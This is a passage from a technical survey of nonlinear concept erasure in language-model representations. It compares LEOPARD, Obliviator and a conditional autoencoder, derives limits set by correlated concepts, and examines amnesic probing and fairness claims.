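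A lower rank $r$ keeps fewer dimensions and makes the erasure stronger. On its own, LEOPARD has trouble removing strong linear signals because training stops before the MMD reaches zero, so the cascaded version described earlier applies LEACE first. Saillenfest and Lemberger compared both versions with FaRM and KRaM, two earlier neural-network erasers that spread out the vectors within each class.

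| Eraser, gender in the biographies | MLP probe for gender (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD with 150 dimensions | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD with 50 dimensions | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| LEOPARD alone with 10 dimensions | 58.8 | 53.4 |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 |

The majority baseline for gender is 53.5%. Going from 150 to 50 dimensions reduced leakage by less than two points but lowered profession accuracy by eleven points.

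A projection has to delete many dimensions to remove a signal that is spread thinly across them. If 500 coordinates each have slightly different variances in the two classes, LEOPARD would have to delete nearly all of them to make the distributions coincide, whereas a nonlinear edit could reshape them. Race in the tweets may be encoded somewhat like this. FaRM and KRaM both reduced the race probe's accuracy to 53.7% and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%. The cascaded LEOPARD with 15 dimensions did worse on both, with race accuracy at 57.2% and sentiment accuracy at 70.2%.

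The description lengths for this experiment are less useful. After erasure they range from 309 to 336 kilobits, although sending the labels of all 176,000 tweets uncompressed would take only 176 kilobits. They are this long mostly because the probes are overconfident.

### Obliviator

The kernelised versions of R-LACE and SAL remove linear information about the label from kernel features. Akbari and colleagues argue that this protects only against linear probes on the edited features. A nonlinear probe on those features can still separate the classes, just as an MLP can after LEACE.

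In the five-point example, a Gaussian kernel turns the points into five linearly independent feature vectors. Linear erasure then deletes one direction, the difference between the class means, which is a weighted sum of all five vectors. This would merge two points only if the difference between their feature vectors lay along that direction, and it never does, because that difference involves only two of the five vectors. The points stay distinct, so a nonlinear probe can still assign each to its class.

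Akbari and colleagues allow an exception for feature maps that make the data approximately Gaussian, but this exception does not always hold when the label is discrete. For example, if $x$ is standard normal and the label indicates whether $|x|$ exceeds 1, $x$ is uncorrelated with the label but still determines it.

Their own method, Obliviator, trains an encoder and applies the kernel to the encoder's output $R$, so that the penalty covers nonlinear functions of the edited vectors. Each round has two steps:

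1. Train a small neural network to lower $\mathrm{HSIC}(R,Z)$ while keeping HSIC high between $R$ and both the original representation and the current round's input. A supervised variant also keeps HSIC high between $R$ and the task label, such as profession.
2. Find the functions of $R$ that covary most with these same variables but have no covariance with the kernel features of $Z$. Their values become the input to the next round.

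Removing the last few points of leakage takes the most time. On BERT without further training, the unsupervised variant took 22 seconds to reduce gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, but 324 seconds to reduce it from 60% to the baseline. On BERT fine-tuned for professions, the whole process took more than an hour.

Akbari and colleagues also tried using a single encoder without rounds. When the encoder had four hidden layers, their MLP probes fell to chance, but an SVM with a narrow Gaussian kernel still predicted gender with about 80% accuracy. The MLPs also reached about 80% after the second step reduced the dimension of the same vectors, so the encoder had left the gender information in a form that the MLPs had failed to learn.

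*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports the same problem with MiMiC, the steering method that matches means and covariances. New probes predicted toxicity from the steered vectors with 71.3% accuracy. Inverting the MiMiC map raised the accuracy to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for untouched vectors.

### The conditional autoencoder

In the same paper, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham take a different approach to preserving information. An encoder $e$ turns the representation into a code of 512 numbers, $R=e(X)$. A decoder $d$ receives the code and the true label, and tries to rebuild the representation. Training minimises

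$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X - d(R,Z)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(R,Z).$$

The decoder gets the label separately, so the code does not have to contain it. Erasure needs only the encoder, which does not take the label as input and so cannot add label information.

The theorem assumes that $X=f(U,Z)$, where $U$ is all the content other than the label, that different pairs $(U,Z)$ always give different representations, and that $U$ is independent of $Z$. If the decoder rebuilds $X$ perfectly and the code is independent of the label, then

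$$I(X;R) = H(X\mid Z) = H(U),$$

and no other label-independent code computed from $X$ retains more information about it. To prove this, Simai and colleagues show that any label-independent code satisfies $I(X;R) = H(X\mid Z) - H(X\mid R,Z)$. Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero.

The theorem concerns what information the code keeps. It assumes that code and label are independent, which would protect against probes, but finite training only approximates independence, as Simai and colleagues acknowledge. Their penalty also misses label information in a code's length, which a probe could use, because the autoencoder, like Obliviator, rescales each code to length one before computing HSIC. This rescaling prevents the encoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking the codes.

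The assumption that $U$ is independent of the label fails for biographies if $U$ includes profession. Simai and colleagues simulated such a failure with three content variables, making one increasingly correlated with the label. Probes for the label stayed at chance throughout. As the correlation grew, that variable became harder to recover from the code, while the other two remained almost fully recoverable.

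On the biographies, the autoencoder kept far more profession information than Obliviator at similar gender accuracy. Most of these figures are approximate:

| Model | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession, autoencoder (%) | Profession, Obliviator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 74 | 56 unsupervised, 61 supervised |
| GPT-2 | 58 | 70 | 56–65 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57 | 76 | 50–70 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63 | 81 | 66–74 |

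The autoencoder used no profession labels. Each method's figures come from whichever of five trained versions had the best trade-off, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. Erasure is only partial in the Llama row, since the majority baseline for gender is 53.7%.

Simai and colleagues chose an MLP with five hidden layers as their main probe and then tried three others. On the BERT biographies, an MLP with four layers predicted gender with 55.6% accuracy, an RBF-kernel SVM with 54.3% and a nearest-neighbour classifier with 56.8%. The highest is 3.1 points above the baseline. The same three probe types predicted profession with 73–75% accuracy.

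They also tested independence without training a probe. An *HSIC permutation test* computes HSIC between the codes and their labels on held-out data, then shuffles the labels 500 times and recomputes it each time. If the true labels give a higher value than 95% of the shuffles, the test rejects independence. When code and label really are independent, this happens about once in twenty tests. The researchers repeated the test on twenty separate samples of each size, using the two sets of tweets:

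| Vectors | Rejections with 1,000 tweets | With 2,000 | With 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited BERT, either set | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Erased, set with mention labels | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Erased, set with sentiment labels | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The codes are clearly not independent of race. The dependence is weak enough that tests on samples of 1,000 tweets never detected it, and HSIC was at least 67 times lower than before erasure. That ratio can't be converted into bits, because shrinking all the vectors lowers HSIC without removing any information. The paper reports no permutation test for the biographies.

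### Erasers invented by AI agents

d_model, a group that trains AI agents to do research on model internals, had its agents invent new erasure algorithms. In a 2026 announcement on the forum LessWrong, it reported that the agents' algorithms outperform LEACE against nonlinear probes while keeping edits "just as surgical". The announcement gives no accuracies and does not define "surgical".

LEACE is easy to beat on nonlinear probes, but beating it with equally small edits would be more impressive. LEACE is already the smallest linear edit that equalises the class means, so if the agents' algorithms also equalise the means and "surgical" refers to the distance moved, they must be nonlinear.

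### The limit set by correlated concepts

Even a perfect eraser would remove some useful information if that information is correlated with the erased concept in the data. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, and 80% of the nurses and 20% of the surgeons are women. Anyone who can read profession from a representation can then guess gender with 80% accuracy.

If the representation is independent of gender, a classifier that uses only the representation must label the same share $q$ of women and men as nurses. But 80% of the women and 20% of the men actually are nurses, so the classifier's error rate is at least $|0.8-q|$ for women and $|q-0.2|$ for men. The two error rates add up to at least 0.6, so accuracy averaged over the two groups can't exceed 70%. Saillenfest and Lemberger credit Zhao and Gordon (2022) with proving this kind of trade-off.

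The classifier reaches 70% only if it gets every male nurse and every female surgeon right and makes all its mistakes on female nurses and male surgeons. If it is equally accurate for women and men within each profession, independence from gender reduces its accuracy to 50%.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, express the limit in terms of information. For any eraser that sees only $X$ and removes all information about $Z$,

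$$I(R;X) = I(R;X\mid Z) \le H(X\mid Z).$$

They assume that there are finitely many possible representations and that each occurs in only one class. The label $Z$ is then a function of the representation $X$, so $H(X\mid Z)=H(X)-H(Z)$. The only unavoidable loss is the label's entropy, which is at most one bit for gender.

An eraser can reach this bound if the classes have the same list of probabilities, even if those probabilities belong to different representations. It does so by merging representations with equal probabilities, one from each class. If the lists differ, perfect erasure is still possible, but it requires a randomised map and loses more. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' method reached the bound in simulations with known distributions, but for real data they had to estimate the distributions. When they erased religion from OpenAI's text embeddings of online comments, their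 method leaked less than FaRM and KRaM and preserved about as much of the original vectors.

Losing only one bit can still remove the information a task needs, because the bound does not distinguish useful information from useless information. In the example of nurses and surgeons, the merging rule gives one code to female nurses, who are 80% of the women, and male surgeons, who are 80% of the men. Male nurses and female surgeons share the other code. The result is independent of gender and reaches the bound, at 0.72 bits. But each code contains equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, so it carries no information about profession.

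This code also satisfies every condition of the autoencoder's theorem. $U$ indicates whether someone's profession is typical for their gender. It is independent of gender, and a decoder that knows the gender can recover the profession from it exactly. The theorem therefore allows an optimal code that is useless for predicting profession without the gender. The 74% on BERT is an experimental result that the theorem does not imply.

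Akbari and colleagues varied the correlation between race and sentiment in a set of labeled tweets. When the two were unrelated, Obliviator lowered race accuracy to 55%, while sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones had the African-American English label, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. They attribute this larger drop to a biased estimate of HSIC, but even an exact estimate would have pushed the encoder to discard sentiment information, because race and sentiment are dependent in the skewed sample.

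The fairness results in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* give an estimate of the limit for the biographies. Let $D$ be the sum, over all 28 professions, of the absolute difference between the shares of women and of men whom a classifier assigns to each profession. Without erasure, $D$ is 0.57. If the true professions are split between the genders in about the same way, then by the argument used for nurses and surgeons, profession accuracy can be at most $1-D/4$, or 86%, in a sample with equally many women and men. Classifiers reach only 80% on the unedited vectors, so this limit alone does not require any loss of accuracy.

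The losses must then come largely from how BERT encodes the two concepts and from the erasers themselves. Results for DeepSeek's vectors support this, since supervised Obliviator reduced gender accuracy to the baseline with only a mild loss in profession accuracy.

The same sum $D$ also gives the accuracy of the check suggested earlier, guessing each person's gender from their predicted profession. In a balanced sample, that accuracy is $\frac12+D/4$. For LEACE followed by LEOPARD with 50 dimensions, $D$ is 0.29, which gives 57%. The MLP probe for gender was trained on the whole vectors but scored 54.1%, barely above its baseline, so it must have missed gender information that is present in the predicted professions.

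For Obliviator on BERT, Akbari and colleagues report an average difference of 0.0147 per profession after erasure, which gives a $D$ of 0.41 and a gender accuracy of 60%. Unless the 0.0147 comes from an earlier stage of the erasure, their gender probes also missed much of the remaining gender information when they fell to the baseline. Simai and colleagues report this kind of measure after erasure only for the sentiment tweets, so their 56% for gender on BERT has not been checked in the same way.

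## What a claim that a concept was removed can assert

A paper that reports removing gender from a representation may be making any of four claims, and a successful nonlinear probe contradicts at most two of them.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What a successful nonlinear probe does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear guardedness: no linear predictor has a lower expected convex loss than the best constant guess | Equal class means, checked on data not used to fit the eraser | Nothing |
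| Certain named probes fail | Test results for those probes, and the smallest signal they could have detected | Refutes it only if that probe is on the list |
| X and Z are independent | A proof from a known data distribution, since tests can only fail to find dependence | Refutes it |
| The model does not use the concept | An experiment that changes the representation and measures the model's output | Leaves it open |

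A claim that specific probes fail to recover a concept can be true even if the representation is not independent of that concept. After LEACE and LEOPARD, for example, a gender probe scored close to its baseline, but guessing gender from people's predicted professions worked better than the probe.

Independence would also rule out the model using label information from X, because anything it computes from X alone would be independent of Z too. Later layers of a transformer also use the vectors of neighbouring words, so for them the whole set of vectors would have to be independent of the label. Lack of use does not imply independence, because a model can leave label information unused.

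In the earlier example, the four clusters are at $(\pm1,\pm1)$, and opposite quadrants share a gender. If the rest of the network uses only $x_1$, it treats women and men alike. If it computes $|x_1+x_2|$, which requires two ReLU units, it gets 2 for one gender and 0 for the other. A quadratic probe recovers gender perfectly in both cases, so we can't infer from its success which network we have.

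### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test whether BERT uses a property by erasing it from the model's vectors and measuring how accurately the model still predicts words. They infer that the model was using the property if accuracy falls, and that the property contributed little if accuracy hardly changes.

"Amnesic Probing" erases a property with INLP and adds two controls. The first deletes the same number of random directions, to measure how much harm any edit of that size does. The second supplies the true value of the property as an extra input and retrains the part of the model after the edit. If accuracy recovers, the edit probably removed little besides the property.

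The table shows results for edits to BERT's last layer, which has 768 dimensions. BERT's input included the words it had to predict, so accuracy starts very high.

| Erased property | Directions deleted | Linear probe before erasure (majority baseline) (%) | Word accuracy, unedited (%) | After random deletion (%) | After INLP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
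| Named-entity type | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |

The part-of-speech result is convincing evidence that the model uses part-of-speech information, at least the linearly encoded part. INLP lowered accuracy by 32 points, while random deletion lowered it by less than five. When the true tags were added as an extra input after erasure, accuracy rose to 97.3%, about the same as with the tags and no erasure. The dependency result is much weaker evidence, because INLP deleted nearly the whole vector and random deletion lowered accuracy almost as much.

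A linear probe could read phrase starts well above its baseline, but erasing them did not make BERT worse at predicting words. A property can therefore be easy to read from a vector even when the model's word predictions don't depend on it there. Elazar and colleagues suggest, as an explanation for the phrase-start result, that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

### What a surviving nonlinear signal does to the inference

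If a model's accuracy does not change after erasure, one can infer that the model does not use the property only if the erasure was complete. Elazar and colleagues write that if a probe gets random accuracy, the model cannot use the information. *LEACE* adds that this holds only if the probes are expressive enough relative to the model. A linear probe does not meet this condition when several transformer layers follow the edit. So if behaviour stays the same after linear erasure, one can conclude only that the model did not need the linear signal at that layer. The model may not use the property, or it may use a nonlinear signal that survived.

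The objection is weaker at the last layer, where Elazar and colleagues treat the rest of the model as a matrix of word vectors that gives each word a linear score. Nonlinear signal can still affect which word scores highest, but no layers remain to decode it. The result for phrase starts is therefore fairly safe as a claim about that final step.

When accuracy falls after erasure, we can still conclude that something in the deleted part mattered, even if some signal survives. But the surviving signal makes the size of the drop hard to interpret. If the model still uses that signal, the drop understates how much the model relies on the property. If the edit also damaged correlated features, or produced vectors unlike any the later layers received in training, the drop overstates that reliance. Both errors can occur at once, so the drop is neither a lower nor an upper bound on that reliance.

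BERT's later layers can recover a concept removed from an earlier one. Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one layer, ran the remaining layers and trained linear probes on their outputs. Compared with probes on the unedited model, these probes lost only 6 to 13 points when the edited layer was one of the first seven, and 17 to 46 points when it was in the second half of the network.

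The later layers had thus made the tags linearly readable again, but the experiment does not show how. They may have decoded a nonlinear signal. For instance, a vector that still identifies the word "of" is enough to work out that the word is a preposition. INLP may also have left some linear signal for later layers to amplify. The tags could also have been recovered from BERT's special marker tokens, which the researchers did not edit and which other positions can read.

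Probes did not always recover the erased concept. In a version where BERT had to predict hidden words, after part of speech was erased at the second layer, later probes scored between 32.7% and 42.1%, not far above the 31.8% baseline.

### The part-of-speech reanalysis

*LEACE* applies amnesic probing to the single-layer BERT edits described earlier, in which LEACE removed 17 dimensions and INLP removed 360. The LEACE edit affected word prediction mildly up to layer 8 and most at layer 11, whereas the INLP edit affected it most at layer 6. *LEACE* concludes that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11.

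INLP's effect probably peaks early because the edit is so large. The random control in this experiment deleted only 18 dimensions, so it doesn't measure the harm from deleting 360. The original study compared INLP with an equally large random deletion, and the largest effect for visible words was 41 points, also at layer 11. The two studies therefore agree better than the contrast between LEACE and INLP suggests, and LEACE gets the result with far less collateral damage.

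However, the conclusion about layer 11 is weaker if later layers can rebuild the tags after an early edit, because early edits would then have little effect on the output even if the early layers use part of speech heavily. Elazar and colleagues found the best recovery after edits to the first seven layers, and LEACE had only mild effects up to layer 8. An edit at layer 11 leaves very few layers to rebuild the tags. The pattern across layers may therefore show where BERT can no longer rebuild the tags, rather than where it uses them.

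*Concept scrubbing*, also introduced in *LEACE*, addresses this problem by editing every layer:

1. Fit LEACE to the input of the first layer and apply it.
2. Run that layer on the edited vectors to get the next layer's input.
3. Fit a new LEACE edit to that input, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

The order matters because each edit changes all the vectors after it. Edits fitted to the unedited model and applied together might leave linear information behind.

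This procedure produced the rise in LLaMA 7B's loss reported earlier, while deleting random subspaces of the same rank did not measurably raise the loss. The comparison is good evidence that the model relies on linearly encoded part-of-speech information, or on something closely correlated with it. But scrubbing cannot rule out that a layer also decodes a nonlinear signal internally and uses it before the next edit.

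The size of the effect is less reliable. Erasing part of speech raised the loss of EleutherAI's Pythia 12B from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte, which is worse than the 2.66 obtained by predicting words from their overall frequency. Losing part of speech alone should not make a model worse than that baseline, so the edited vectors must also have disrupted the later layers.

### Fairness and stacked classifiers

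For fairness, which claim is needed depends on whether the vectors will feed one fixed classifier or others will train new classifiers on them.

The biographies illustrate the difference. *LEACE* uses the same root-mean-square gap between women and men as Singh and colleagues. With a classifier apparently trained on the unedited vectors, though the description is ambiguous, erasing gender reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and profession accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. Retraining the classifier on the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158, reversing about two thirds of its reduction.

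The retrained classifier was still a logistic regression, and the means for women and men were equal overall. But their means can differ within a profession, and choosing the highest of 28 scores is a nonlinear step.

The stacked classifiers of Ravfogel and colleagues rely on that step. Processing a vector cannot increase its total information about a label, but it can make more of that information usable by a linear predictor, because the first classifier can apply a nonlinear transformation that the second could not apply alone.

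If the first classifier outputs only yes or no, the second can only copy that answer, reverse it or ignore it. Each option amounts to a single threshold on a linear score of the original vector, so if no such threshold predicts gender, the two classifiers together can't either. The proof assumes that each classifier outputs only two probability values, one for each side of its threshold.

As the lopsided example showed, equal means do not rule out a threshold that predicts gender.

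If the first classifier has more than two output classes, the second can group those classes in ways that no single threshold allows. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that such a pair of classifiers can recover gender completely if flat boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one gender. The four quadrants are the simplest case.

The result also shows that a concept erased from a language model's last layer can still affect the output. This corrects an earlier argument that it could not, because the output layer is linear. Each word's score is linear, so its average is the same for both classes. But the most probable word is the one with the highest of tens of thousands of scores, and which word that is can depend on the concept. The result does not show that this leakage is large.

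Even full independence does not guarantee that a classifier will treat men and women in the same profession equally. In the earlier example of nurses and surgeons, the most accurate classifier that is independent of gender makes all its mistakes on female nurses and male surgeons. Anyone who cares about this difference in error rates has to measure it separately.

### Whether linear erasure is a meaningful standard

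The main argument for linear erasure is that networks often encode features in linear subspaces. *LEACE* cites interpretability research supporting this and suggests that nonlinear methods may be unnecessary for deep networks. On this view, a nonlinear probe that succeeds after LEACE may be decoding information that the model never uses, and removing it would also remove useful information without changing the model's behaviour.

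Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, provide some of the best evidence for this view, because they measure information with the language model's own word predictions instead of a probe. They studied verbal number, the difference between "walk" and "walks".

They first show why independence can be too strict a test. In their example, a language has only two verbs. "Walk" is always plural and occurs 30% of the time, and "go" is always singular and occurs 70% of the time. Even after the number component of a vector is perfectly erased, the next verb can be predicted from the vector, and the verb determines the number. The vector therefore retains all 0.88 bits of information about number in this language. Making it independent of number would require erasing the verb too.

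They break the correlation artificially by splitting each vector into a concept part and a remainder, then combining the concept part from one context with the remainder from another. If the remainder still affects whether the model produces a singular or a plural, the erasure missed something that the model uses. In the example, a remainder that encodes only the verb passes this test, because the model can now produce "walks" as well as "walk".

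By this measure, the single dimension that LEACE identifies held a large share of the information about grammatical number, and removing it left other information relatively intact. Guerner and colleagues also used that dimension to control whether two language models generated a singular or plural verb. The same approach did not work for grammatical gender in French. The results support linear erasure for one concept at the point where a model chooses its next word, but they do not rule out that earlier layers use nonlinear signals.

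The hypothesis that a concept occupies a linear subspace also does not imply that mean-matching erasure will remove the concept. In the four-cluster example, all the information about gender lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, but no direction in that plane separates the genders. Deleting the plane would erase gender, but LEACE would delete nothing because the genders have the same mean.

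Another argument for the linear standard is that a probe's success may reflect correlated features. *Beyond Decodability* (Chrupała, 2026) raises this problem for probes in general and reverses the usual direction with an *encoding probe*, which reconstructs a model's vectors from interpretable features to compare their contributions. In text and speech models, syntactic and lexical features contributed independently. After an erasure, the method could be used to test whether gender still helps reconstruct biography vectors once profession is known. But a version that predicts only average vectors would miss gender information in the covariances.

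Linear guardedness also has the practical advantage that an eraser can achieve it exactly on the fitting data. *LEACE* conjectures that protecting a label from every nonlinear probe without destroying other information is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose. Recent independence-based erasers have kept more useful information than this might suggest, but their outputs are only approximately independent of the label.

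The later layers of a network are themselves nonlinear. An MLP probe with one hidden layer is simpler than the transformer layers that follow most edits, so those layers could in principle extract whatever the probe can. BERT's recovery of part-of-speech tags is evidence that this can happen in practice. *LEACE* also raises the possibility that if developers scrub a concept during training, gradient descent might learn to encode it in completely nonlinear ways.

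A probe can recover a signal that the model doesn't use, and there is little direct evidence that trained models use class covariance. One informal experiment examined ESM-2, a protein language model trained to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the sequence. The two classes were helices and strands, which are structures that parts of a protein fold into. After an edit targeting the difference between the class means, a second edit modelled on QLEACE lowered the likelihood of the true amino acid by 2%. The experimenter concluded that ESM-2 still uses the shape of the two class distributions.

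A 2% drop is small, and an edit that reshapes each class can do harm just by giving the later layers unfamiliar vectors. For the drop to be good evidence that the model uses covariances, equally large edits unrelated to helices and strands would have to do clearly less damage.

The steering experiments of Singh and colleagues have a similar limitation. Matching covariances as well as means made GPT-2's output less toxic than matching means alone, but it also moved the vectors farther, and the extra distance may account for part of the difference. Neither experiment would justify saying that language models generally read concepts from class covariances, and the success of linear erasure for verbal number doesn't justify saying that they don't.
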